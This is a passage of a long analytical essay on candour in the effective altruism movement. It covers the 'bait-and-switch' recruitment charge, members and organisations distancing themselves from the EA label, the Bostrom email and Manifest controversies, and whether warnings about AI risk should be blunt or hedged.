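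CEA did act quickly on criticism at least once. After Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, Robinson announced that CEA would not give Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its conferences, for the foreseeable future. He said the movement had once "extended trust too easily and too fast" and that he feared a repeat. This was a sensible lesson to draw from FTX, and applying it publicly to a fellow organisation took some nerve. It was also much easier than acting in the earlier cases, because Manifund is small, CEA doesn't depend on it, and Ellison had already been to prison.

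## Are its members candid about their aims and affiliations?

Effective altruists publish a great deal about what they want and why, but some become vague when a journalist asks whether they belong to the movement. Critics complain that the movement recruited people by promoting malaria nets while its leaders cared more about AI, and that members have played down their ties to the movement since FTX collapsed.

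The movement has a written standard for its members' honesty. In *What is effective altruism?*, a statement of guiding principles from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), members undertake to "strive to be honest and trustworthy", on the grounds that doing good depends on trust and accurate information. They also undertake to compare ways of helping without committing themselves "at the outset to any particular cause". Holden Karnofsky, Toby Ord, Peter Singer and 80,000 Hours all endorsed the statement. CEA acknowledged in *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* that it has no means of enforcing the statement except community norms.

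Integrity is not among the four core principles on CEA's newer list. One of the people who revised the list explained that integrity is extremely important, but that plenty of other communities would endorse it too. The revised text also accidentally omitted a paragraph calling for high standards of honesty, which was restored after readers noticed.

The original promise rules out lying but leaves open how much information members must volunteer. In the same paragraph, members say they value the movement's reputation, which some might take as a reason to disclose less. A fair test of candour is whether the listener would have wanted to know what the member left out.

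### The bait-and-switch charge

The main scholarly case against members' candour is Gleiberman (2023), *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part, and analysed 4,836 documents. Gleiberman argues that effective altruists used the same words in two senses. To the public, "impartiality" meant caring about people however far away they live, but among committed members it mostly meant caring about people however far in the future they live. "Cause neutrality" publicly meant not favouring a disease because a relative had died of it, while to insiders it meant that global health itself was probably not the best cause. Accepting the first meaning therefore brought a newcomer closer to accepting the second.

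Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, went further in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* in 2024, arguing that the founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits. She quoted a series of old posts by members, in which "x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad:

- In 2011 an influential member writing as "utilitymonster" approved of the careers group that became 80,000 Hours talking about "lives saved" in public. The group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" and direct resources there later.
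- In 2012 William MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation".
- In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the rest of the movement mattered only for bringing people to "the actual plot".
- In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI charities like himself agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".
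- In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising organisation prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

Some members were uneasy about this at the time. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, found that the core members mostly thought the far future mattered more than the public material suggested. He agreed with them but said, acknowledging some exaggeration, that the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

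Defenders reply that the movement never hid its interest in AI. Weiss-Blatt found the quotations on public forums. 80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016, and Singer's popular introduction of 2015 ended with a chapter on extinction. Gleiberman partly agrees, calling the agenda "hidden in plain sight" and accepting that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good. The work on poverty was also real. GiveWell's donors have given at least $2 billion, which would be a strange amount to spend just to draw people into the movement's work on AI.

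This reply is convincing against the claim of a secret plan. The quotations come from different people over seven years, and Yudkowsky didn't run CEA. MacAskill was describing where an argument leads, not telling anyone to conceal it. The reply is much weaker against the complaint that newcomers were misled, because a student at an introductory talk in 2014 had probably never heard of the forums where members discussed their real views. "Utilitymonster" and Alexander did recommend saying less in public about the cause they thought most important, and a newcomer would have wanted to know that.

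While promoting *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, MacAskill wrote that he had taken a long time to come around to longtermism, and that he had tried to make the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. But a decade earlier he was writing that existential risk dwarfed poverty. That claim was conditional, and he may have seen the force of the argument for years before accepting it. Still, readers of the book probably thought he had come to longtermism more recently than they would have if they had read his forum posts.

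Donors to malaria charities have little to complain about, since their money bought nets, but recruits choosing a career had more at stake. A former manager of CEA's grants to local groups has said that between 2018 and 2021 the programme judged groups mainly by whether members took potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers often gave careers advice one to one, so their funding could depend on what the person they were advising decided to do. The manager now considers this a mistake. This incentive seems a more serious problem than the old forum posts, because even a sincere organiser could have a reason to steer people towards an answer CEA had already chosen.

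The movement has since become more open about this. A 2019 guide for members warned that talking only about popular causes could feel like a "bait and switch", and advised mentioning a wide range. A later forum post, *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, urged members to lead with the danger of extinction. In August 2024 Zachary Robinson, in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, insisted that effective altruism is not the same as AI safety, longtermism or giving to charity. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, now concentrates on AI. People can reasonably object to that choice, but the organisation states it clearly on its website.

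Something similar may be happening within AI safety. One member complained of meeting people who had finished a popular introductory course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about extinction. The most accessible summary in the course's reading covered discrimination, copyright and lost privacy first. The member thought organisations were choosing milder subjects to attract talented people and expecting them to work out the rest once hired. If so, these organisations are using milder subjects to recruit people, as critics say effective altruism once did with malaria nets.

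### Four ways of keeping a distance

The second complaint, about affiliations, covers several kinds of behaviour, and only some of them are dishonest:

- **Lying about a tie** means saying something about it that one knows to be false. This plainly breaks the movement's promise.
- **Leaving a tie unmentioned** can be harmless or misleading, depending on who is listening. A doctor treating malaria needn't tell patients who inspired her career, but somebody advising a government on AI law should say who pays them.
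- **Declining a label** is honest if the person doesn't use it to deny the facts behind it. People can give a tenth of their income to GiveWell's charities and still dislike calling themselves effective altruists.
- **Having left the movement** is a change of mind, and nobody owes it lifelong membership. But a former member who is asked about it should admit to having been one.

In 2025 Wired asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, about effective altruism. She answered, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism". She said she did not identify with the terminology and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

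A post on the EA Forum accused Anthropic of a lack of candour and listed its connections to the movement. Besides Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, the author noted that her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and that Askell, MacAskill's former wife, was the 67th. Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn had all been early investors. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise a good deal of control over the company, were at the time Robinson, who runs CEA, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. The author trusted Anthropic's leaders less for not saying that many people there were motivated by the movement's principles, but wasn't asking them to call the company an EA organisation.

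The replies were divided. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist found the quotations misleading in isolation and wouldn't have said them, but added that it is hard to look good when a journalist picks out your most damaging public statements and quotes them out of context. Another member noted that the whole dispute was about 44 words, that the pledges were more than ten years old, and that Wired's own article had mentioned several of the links. A third found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Some commenters thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone. Others replied that people building a technology this powerful should expect scrutiny of their past beliefs.

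It would be too strong to call either answer a lie. Amodei is entitled to decline the label, and "outdated" is an opinion, though an odd one given that the movement's chief organiser sat on her company's trust. Her remark about not being "the expert" is worse because, while it may be literally true, it suggests that she knows little about the subject, which is very hard to believe. Askell was speaking about the company rather than herself, and she was hardly hiding her pledge, which she displays on her own website. But her answer would suggest to a stranger that effective altruists are about as common at Anthropic as at any other technology company.

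Both answers left out ties that readers would have wanted to know about, particularly since Anthropic's shares may soon pay for much of the movement. The article doesn't record exactly what Wired asked, which is a reason not to judge the answers too harshly. Still, Amodei could easily have answered frankly that her husband was prominent in the movement, and that she had once been enthusiastic about it but no longer used the name. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disclosed much more than that when he moved to Anthropic a few months later.

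### Why people say "EA-adjacent"

Many people now describe themselves as "EA-adjacent", meaning that they share the movement's ideas or contacts but do not count themselves as members. For some, the label is accurate. One person discovered the movement through the FTX scandal, read Singer and MacAskill, took an introductory course and began giving 5 per cent of their income to effective charities, but has serious doubts about utilitarianism and has never been to a conference.

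Some people who cheerfully called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 have since dropped the label but kept the same job, friends and beliefs. One member argued in a 2025 essay that they were reacting to a kind of trauma. They had watched a student philosophy club grow into a worldwide movement with tens of billions of dollars behind it. Then, within days, it lost more than half the money, and newspapers everywhere were writing about its most famous donor as a criminal. Because the movement was the centre of their lives, they assumed that outsiders blamed it as much as they did, but the author thought most outsiders had barely heard of it. The author also pointed to cautious communications advice, fear of guilt by association, and members copying the evasions of people they admired.

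Other members said instead that people avoid labels because they want others to judge their arguments. A New York Yankees fan who predicts that the team will win the World Series gets less credit for the forecast than someone who just follows baseball. The habit of avoiding the label is older than the scandal. Members had long said that effective altruism was a question rather than an ideology, and one British member recalled that many people working on its causes avoided the name before 2020.

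Both explanations are probably right about some people. Fear for their reputation explains why so many people dropped this label after FTX, while a general dislike of labels doesn't. But some had other reasons to leave. One forum member had dropped the name before the scandal because they thought the movement's leaders had responded feebly to concerns about racism. Others disagree with the movement about AI, and people at Anthropic have an obvious reason to, since some of the strongest opposition to the company comes from effective altruists.

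The baseball comparison also shows why wanting a fair hearing doesn't justify hiding a tie. A Yankees fan who keeps quiet about it is just as biased, but his listeners don't know they have a good reason to be sceptical. An AI researcher needn't open every talk by listing the conferences he attends. But if Coefficient Giving funds his salary and he is recommending a law that it favours, his audience should be able to take that into account.

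### A new name and an old one

Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The old name had never mentioned effective altruism and the stated reasons for the change were more ordinary, so it is weak evidence of another attempt to escape the label. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), outsiders thought of the organisation as a branch of Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, although it now worked with many donors. A dozen partners had put more than $125 million into its fund against lead poisoning. People also confused it with better-known organisations, with some journalists thinking it was part of OpenAI and some grant applicants taking it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

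The staff also felt that "Open" no longer suited the organisation. In the early years they had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and had even written candidly about the possible drawbacks of people they hired. As the organisation grew, this "didn't scale well". They deserve some credit for admitting this, but publishing less about its reasoning matters more than the new name, because it makes a funder harder for outsiders to check. Each of its funds now displays its own selection of featured grants instead of sharing one central database, and lists only the donors who agree to be named.

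Coefficient Giving told forum members that its relationship with effective altruism (EA) had not changed and that it would keep funding groups like CEA. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was just as direct with an outsider about the connection, though he kept his distance from the label. When Smith (2026) asked him about the EA label in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said it had "a lot of baggage", but that EA's goal was "pretty core" to his organisation's work and that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure".

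Robinson, by contrast, decided to keep CEA's name and repair it. The board was willing to consider a new direction when it was looking for a chief executive after the FTX scandal, and he could have renamed the organisation, broken it up or turned it into an AI group. In March 2025 he wrote in *Stewardship* that the movement had spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch" and had let its critics define it. He wanted members to be able to work elsewhere without having to "hide or disguise their ideas or associations".

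The results so far are mixed. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Robinson (2026) reported that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. But he conceded that CEA's work on effective altruism's name had not yet produced results outside the community. He had hoped to expand the communications team from one person to seven but ended the year with three, partly because the movement's damaged name made some candidates nervous about the job.

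The former grants manager, who also worked for CEA's funding arm until March 2026, thinks the strategy is aimed at the wrong problem. CEA wants its communications to be "honest and positive", and the manager asked what happens when something true and relevant about the movement isn't positive. The manager argued that the movement had lost people's trust over FTX and deserved to lose at least some of it, so there was a limit to what better publicity could fix. This is a fair warning, though CEA can publish unflattering truths as well as positive publicity. Robinson's long account of Effective Ventures' mistakes was honest and not very positive, and it probably did more for CEA's credibility than a cheerful advertisement would have.

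### Who is left to use the name

Even if everyone who avoids the label has a sensible reason, the movement may suffer. Suppose 100 respected people each decide whether to call themselves effective altruists. Each person who does loses 10 points through awkward questions and lost opportunities, but improves the name's standing, which gives all 100 people 1 point each. If everyone uses the label, each person ends up with 100 − 10 = 90 points. Anyone who drops it while the others keep it gets 99. Each person is 9 points better off without the label, whatever the others do, but if all 100 drop it, each gets 0 points instead of 90.

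The numbers are invented, but members describe a similar problem. People take money, staff and ideas from the movement, then avoid its name in case of another scandal. The public then hears less about the respectable people who share its ideas and more about Bankman-Fried, who can't dissociate himself from it. That makes the name more embarrassing and gives the next person a stronger reason to drop it. MacAskill has argued that members have something like a civic duty to keep identifying with the movement. The former grants manager was doubtful, because local groups and introductory courses offer experienced members very little, and people don't usually feel much duty towards a community that isn't meant for them.

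Robinson thinks the problem is getting smaller. One of the EA Forum's most popular posts ever is an April Fools' joke by a CEA employee about people who insist they are only "EA-adjacent". A woman who had avoided anything that would put effective altruism on her CV told the post's author that reading it had embarrassed her, and she applied for a job at CEA. This is encouraging but slight evidence, because it comes from an organisation with a strong interest in the answer and people who apply to work there aren't typical.

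Honesty doesn't require anyone to solve this problem. Berger can describe his organisation's ties accurately and still leave others to use the label. If members want more people to use the name, they will have to make it less of a burden or more useful, because nobody should have to help the movement's reputation by claiming a belief or loyalty they don't have.

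## Does frankness about offensive subjects earn trust or lose it?

It seems to do both. Some members trust the movement more when its thinkers refuse to disown an unpopular claim under pressure, while others, including some of the people the claims are about, trust it less. Nobody has measured either effect, so the evidence comes mainly from two disputes, one about an old email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the other about the guests at a forecasting festival.

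### Bostrom's email

In 1996, as a student in London, Bostrom posted in a thread about offensive ways of communicating on the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed science fiction and future technology. He wrote, in cruder words, that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it true. According to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, he added that he had begun to doubt he would have "much success with most people" if he talked like that, because they would hear it as hatred. He used a racial slur to illustrate what they would hear, but he stated the claim about intelligence as his own view.

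Bostrom republished the email himself on 9 January 2023. He explained in *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, and he wanted to "get ahead of this". The Daily Beast and Vice soon reported it. Vice noted that critics had already called longtermist thought eugenicist, partly because Bostrom had worried about "dysgenic pressures", meaning that humanity's abilities might decline if less able people had more children.

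In the apology, he called the email disgusting, rejected it completely and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity, and he listed charities he had supported, including GiveDirectly and the Black Health Alliance. He said he would leave others to judge whether genes contribute to differences between groups, because it wasn't his field. He then wrote a long paragraph on eugenics, condemning its history but favouring letting parents choose genetic screening and some enhancements.

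He didn't say whether he still thought the sentence was true, why he had written it, or what was wrong with it apart from the slur. He said the email did not represent his views "then or now", which is puzzling, because in the email he had said he believed the sentence. He may have been showing off in 1996, or he may have meant that he had never felt the contempt people would read into it. Readers had to guess. He also wrote about possible smear campaigns before apologising, and never mentioned how Black readers might feel.

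Oxford University investigated and gave Bostrom its conclusions on 10 August 2023. According to the extract he added to his page, the university did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and it believed his apology was sincere. This is decent evidence about his character, since the university had seven months to investigate. But the extract omits some text and gives no reasons, so readers can't learn from it what he believes about the sentence.

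### CEA's statement and the reaction to it

CEA responded on 12 January with a one-paragraph statement, which Hashim (2023) posted as *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. CEA began with the "core belief that all people count equally" and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". The statement linked to neither the email nor the apology, so readers couldn't be sure which words CEA meant.

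Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that this wasn't a core belief. He pointed out that common measures of health benefits give more weight to young people than to old ones, and that artificial minds might count for more or less than human ones. In one archived copy of the thread, his objection had a score of 177 and CEA's statement had 5. Other members found him obtuse. They took the sentence to mean that an improvement in one person's life matters as much as the same improvement in anyone else's, a commonplace idea in the movement. That seems the natural reading in a reply to a racist email, and Habryka himself thought people were worth basically the same.

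His complaint about how the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had communicated was stronger. One of CEA's leaders later admitted, in the comments on its statement, that CEA had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and should not have posted it for members. The leader also wrote that truthfully saying what you believe is "almost always more important than anything else". Another commenter asked how this fitted with CEA's media policy, which forbade employees to comment on controversial issues without permission.

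Members were divided about Bostrom too. One was glad that he hadn't let pressure change what he said about the evidence, while another thought he hadn't taken responsibility. Their posts scored 156 and 231 respectively in the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology*, an index of the discussion. One commenter accused CEA of "publicly knifing" a founding figure and said nobody could trust a movement that did this. Another replied that staying silent about a leader's bad behaviour would protect his comfort and harm everyone else. A movement needs both the trust that colleagues will stand by one another, which concerned the first commenter, and the trust that newcomers will be safe, which concerned the second, but here it could hardly keep one without damaging the other.

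### The guests at Manifest

Manifest is an annual festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast. Manifold Markets, a company that runs such a market, and Manifund, the small funding body that later hired Caroline Ellison, held the June 2024 festival at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue they rented from Lightcone. On 16 June the Guardian reported that the guests included people with ties to eugenics and scientific racism. The same article covered a lawsuit alleging that FTX's money had helped to buy the venue, a claim Habryka denied.

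The blogger Bentham's Bulldog complained in *Against the Guardian’s hit piece on Manifest* of "bizarre factual errors", one of which the Guardian corrected. An attendee's Quillette article, *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), called the reporting lamentable. Combining the two stories made the organisers look worse than either would have alone. But the errors didn't disprove the claim about the guests, and attendees supported it. A pseudonymous attendee, in *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), classed eight special guests at Manifest and a sister event under eugenics or "human biodiversity", a newer name for race science.

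A member of the Lighthaven team said that fortnight's events had more than 70 invited speakers, so the eight made up about one in nine. Most of the programme was about other things, but one in nine is still a lot for a festival about forecasting. A commenter noted that the organisers had made little use of actuaries and safety engineers, whose work is at least as relevant to forecasting.

Austin Chen, who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, made the main defence in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), where he stood by all of them. Much of the argument was about Richard Hanania, a political writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier and has since renounced them. Chen invited him because he had promoted prediction markets and run a forecasting contest with Manifold. When another speaker withdrew over Hanania in 2023, Chen replied in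 Manifold's letter *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) that he believed in second chances and that a forecasting conference should bring together people who disagree.

Before the 2024 festival, the organisers worried that they were inviting too many controversial people. Chen feared "evaporative cooling", in which provocative guests put off reasonable ones, so the next crowd is more provocative. He tried to balance the list with people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have done more of this.

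Attendees gave the festival an average of 9.0 out of 10, but that score excludes people who stayed away. One of them was a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank and would normally have been very keen to go. A Black attendee, Isa, nearly stayed away because of Hanania and then overheard someone ask him why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". Isa found many of the provocative guests friendly and had a good time, but thought plenty of reasonable people wouldn't have, and asked others not to treat their reaction as a lack of curiosity.

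Chen said Manifest was mostly not an EA event. He guessed that 15 to 25 per cent of attendees identified with the movement, and no EA funder had sponsored the festival. But he and his two fellow organisers called themselves "proudly EA", and a newspaper reader had little reason to distinguish the festival from the movement.

### Why tolerate it?

Outsiders rely on effective altruists to report things that people don't want to hear, such as that a popular charity achieves nothing. They can rely on such reports only if members aren't afraid to make them. If everyone who criticises a charity loses their job, an outsider can't tell whether a lack of criticism means that the charity is excellent or that its critics are frightened. Defenders of frankness think the same applies to offensive claims, and that a group that punishes a claim for being unwelcome, without asking whether it is true, can't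 be trusted when it says the claim is false.

They also doubt that anyone could keep a ban narrow. One of Manifest's disputed speakers talked about screening embryos for traits that many genes influence, and a commenter who supported "designer babies" asked whether that view would become taboo by association. The problem is real, because parents already use some genetic screening and Bostrom's academic work on enhancement raises serious questions. The member of the Lighthaven team also worried that excluding people doesn't correct itself, since someone who loses the chance to speak may also lose the chance to complain about it.

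The argument for frankness is sound, but it doesn't show that a group must welcome every claim. Members argue about insect suffering, whether to stop wild animals from eating one another, and whether it might be better if China won the AI race. Declining to host a discussion of race and intelligence doesn't show that such a group is afraid of controversy. The argument also depends on the claims having a fair chance of being true. One attendee admitted to starting conversations about race science at the events and was willing to call them racist. The same person thought many of the field's claims were junk, as were many progressive claims about race.

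Willingness to offend isn't always a sign of courage, either. It is good evidence of honesty when the speaker suffers for it, as when an employee tells her boss that his favourite project has failed. According to the pseudonymous attendee, people interested in race science at Manifest tested one another with euphemisms such as "demographics", and those who were good company could expect an invitation to an afterparty. They weren't being especially frank, and some of them made friends that way.

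### Whom it drives away

Ben Millwood, another forum member, thought "controversial" was the wrong word for the beliefs in dispute and called them "exclusionary" instead. He argued that disagreements among physicists about quantum mechanics don't keep anyone away, but racist beliefs are about people who are in the room or might like to be, and they threaten those people's standing to take part.

A critic replied that any belief will put somebody off. An anti-nuclear campaigner might avoid a conference with a pro-nuclear speaker, and if every such person could have a speaker removed, there would be no speakers left. This is a good objection to letting anyone who takes offence decide, but Millwood answered that the campaigner would stay away because he thinks the speaker is wrong. A Black forecaster might stay away because the organisers are honouring someone who has been hostile to her over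 something she can't change, and she can't get around that by winning any argument.

The resulting loss of trust may be rational. Few outsiders have time to check a movement's work, so they judge it partly by whom it takes seriously. If its members listen respectfully to badly supported claims with a terrible history, an outsider may reasonably conclude that they are poor judges of evidence or don't much care who gets hurt. The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom’s perfect congruence with bigotry* drew a much broader conclusion from the apology, that philanthropy can coexist with racism and often supports it. One man's email is weak evidence for that, but the conclusion was easy to reach when Bostrom hadn't said what he believed.

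Exclusion can also damage trust among people on the right. Habryka said conservatives had told him for years that they felt unwelcome at EA events. Chen, in the comments on *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, suspected that the movement lost more good people to its left-leaning views than to its tolerance of the right, but admitted this was "super vibes-based". Most of the other side's evidence is no better. Forum posts come from people annoyed enough to write, and seldom from those who looked briefly at the movement and left.

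### Public relations and honour

Two years before the Bostrom affair, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, distinguished managing public relations from guarding one's honour. *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (Salamon, 2021) argued that people who manage public relations try to predict what will upset others and avoid saying it. Because they have no fixed standard to meet, they come to fear imagined threats and end up saying very little. People who guard their honour choose a standard, keep to it and try to be known for keeping to it. Her example was the Lannisters, the family in *Game of Thrones* who always pay their debts. By "reputation" she meant this kind of honour, which is closer to trustworthiness than to whatever outsiders happen to believe.

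Bostrom's apology looks partly like public relations and partly like candour. He published first to get ahead of his enemies, worried about how they would frame the email, and listed his donations. But he also refused to rule out a genetic explanation and discussed eugenics, when a publicist would surely have told him to deny the first and leave out the second. His defenders therefore saw integrity in the parts that harmed him most.

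But he only half kept the standard they admired. If his rule was to say what he believed, he should have said whether he still believed the sentence, even if the answer was "I don't know". He also should have said what he had done wrong, if his rule was to own up when he had wronged people. He might have lost his job over a franker apology if he still believed the sentence, but readers would have learned what they most wanted to know.

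An honourable organisation can condemn racism, but CEA's paragraph does worse on Salamon's test because it was vague about what it condemned. It was vague because CEA had written it for reporters to quote, but members needed enough information to judge for themselves.

Salamon's distinction helps people spot evasions, but it doesn't tell them which standards to keep. Her other example was a gentleman of 1800 who fought a duel for his honour, and she accepted that society had set his standard. Society now expects people not to demean others because of their race, and keeping to that standard is more than public relations. Salamon has said she wants a community whose members "say what they think is true" and attend to the parts of their reputation they actually care about, an aim many of Bostrom's critics could have shared.

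### Honesty or a place on the programme

At Manifest the two sides disagreed much less about honesty than about which subjects and speakers deserved attention. The critics asked Chen not to give Hanania a platform, but nobody asked Hanania to say something he didn't believe. Chen already chose guests for having something interesting to share, which excluded thousands of honest people. Millwood said he wouldn't invite vaccine sceptics to a conference, but he would gladly hear someone with good reasons for thinking the new malaria vaccines weren't effective enough to be worth the money. Effective altruists would find that news very unwelcome, but they would need to know it.

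Honesty mattered more in Bostrom's case because he had put the claim in writing and then raised it again. Declining to discuss it was no longer neutral, and even people who thought the subject deserved no attention could still want a straight answer from him.

Some critics weren't entirely frank either. A volunteer at Manifest commented on *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* that associating with scientific racists drove away the kind of people the movement needs. David Thorstad, a philosophy professor who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, objected to this way of arguing. The volunteer agreed, and explained that they had written the comment "strategically to be persuasive" on the forum. They actually believed that scientific racism is false and immoral, whatever its effect on recruitment. They had left this out because they expected the audience to respond better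 to an argument about harm to the movement, which is the kind of calculation Salamon warned against.

The organisers haven't changed their approach much. Thorstad has listed disputed speakers at every Manifest from 2023 to 2026, several of them more than once. People who admired Chen's openness in 2024 can see that he meant it, but there has been little to bring back those who stayed away because of the guests.

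## Should warnings about AI be blunt or hedged?

Someone who warns about AI can describe the danger plainly and still admit how unsure they are. People who argue over how AI safety advocates should talk often treat the two as opposites, assuming that giving odds is timid and that mentioning extinction implies certainty. A festival can leave offensive claims about race off its programme and carry on, but governments have to make decisions about AI, so an adviser can fail them by saying too little or too much.

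"Hedging" can mean at least three things. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation works four times in five is reporting real uncertainty. If she is fairly sure he has cancer but calls it "something to keep an eye on", she is softening her view to suit him. She may also avoid mentioning the cancer and talk about his blood pressure instead. The odds help him decide what to do, but the soft phrase and the silence leave him worse informed, even if she means well.

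Silence is the hardest to judge, because nobody can mention everything. A specialist who advises a ministry on chip exports needn't raise extinction at every meeting. But if the minister asks what worries her most about AI, and she talks about copyright when extinction worries her more, he will leave with a false belief even though everything she said was true.

### One chance in five

Suppose a minister asks an adviser how dangerous advanced AI is, and she believes there is a 20 per cent chance that it will kill most people in the next few decades. The minister would back binding safety rules if he thought the chance was at least 5 per cent, and an international halt if he thought it was at least 50 per cent.

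| What she says | Chance he is likely to infer | What he backs |
|---|---|---|
| "One chance in five that this kills most people" | 20% | Binding rules |
| "AI raises important safety questions" | 1% or less | Nothing new |
| "AI will kill us all" | Close to 100% | An international halt |

Only the top answer tells him what she believes. If she says that AI raises important safety questions, he will reasonably conclude that she isn't very worried, because people say the same about smaller risks such as electric scooters. The statement is true, but if she chose it to avoid alarming him, she has misled him about the one thing he asked. "AI will kill us all" makes the chance sound about five times larger than she thinks it is, and changes "most people" to "everyone".

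She may think that a 20 per cent risk already justifies a halt. Many people would agree, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-five chance of crashing. In that case she should give him the figure and then recommend the halt. If she inflates the figure to get the halt, she is making his decision for him.

She should also tell him what the figure depends on and how firm it is, including whether she would find anything from 5 to 40 per cent believable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the size of the risk. That is right, and it matters especially to a minister, who can help reduce the risk. She can still give him numbers by saying that the chance is perhaps one in five if companies carry on as they are and one in twenty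 under strict rules.

### The case for saying it plainly

The angriest attack on softened warnings came from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety who thought it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, but who believed this was politically impossible. These people feared that politicians would take them less seriously on smaller proposals if they called for a stop. So they backed the smaller proposals, kept quiet about the rest and avoided saying anything strictly false.

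Leahy and Alfour called this lying. They defined lying as hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. They wrote that many safety researchers praised these policies loudly while privately thinking that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI. Leahy and Alfour then kept hearing that they were in a minority and that most of the field saw an acceptable way to continue. Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

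The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that people can voice without sounding like cranks. Leahy and Alfour also pointed out that AI researchers complain about this window while helping to set it, since politicians judge what is extreme partly by what researchers say. Each researcher who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak, much as each respected person who drops the name "effective altruist" makes it harder for others to keep. Leahy and Alfour admitted that honest people would take "a personal hit in the short term".

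The most popular reply on the EA Forum was that people don't normally call this lying, and that "mislead" would have been fairer. The commenter added that someone can want a $20 minimum wage but campaign for $15 because it might pass, without deceiving anybody. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, expressed exasperation at such replies, including one reader's argument that omissions can't be lies because witnesses in court swear separately to tell "the whole truth".

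The critics are right about the word and about second-best proposals. But the campaigner for $15 does mislead people if she lets them think $15 is her ideal, or joins in when others call $20 absurd. Leahy and Alfour's complaint is strongest against anyone who did the equivalent with a halt to AGI. It is weaker on motive. They accused people of lying for "personal gain", but someone who softens a view to keep a minister listening may gain nothing else by it. Their evidence also came mostly from private conversations, which outsiders can't check. A commenter under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* made the more useful demand that anyone who calls a compromise pragmatic should show that the alternatives wouldn't work and that the compromise won't increase the danger.

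Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in 2025 and argued that bluntness works. In the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

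Soares also cited SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to ask for much tougher rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that it had still been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because politicians took it for an ordinary attempt by big companies to burden their rivals. He thought listeners could tell that something was "fishy" when people who believed that everyone might die asked for an annual report.

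He conceded that the veto fitted both explanations, but his point about fishiness is still a good one. A minister who is told there is a one in five chance of mass death, and is then asked for more paperwork, may well wonder whether the adviser means it. That is a reason to explain why a small proposal would help, but it doesn't show that a larger one would have passed.

Soares was promoting his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out that September. They argue that engineers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose what goals a system will end up with, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to kill everyone and have reason to. The title is blunt but conditional. They think nobody has to build a superintelligence, so even they aren't quite saying "AI will kill us all".

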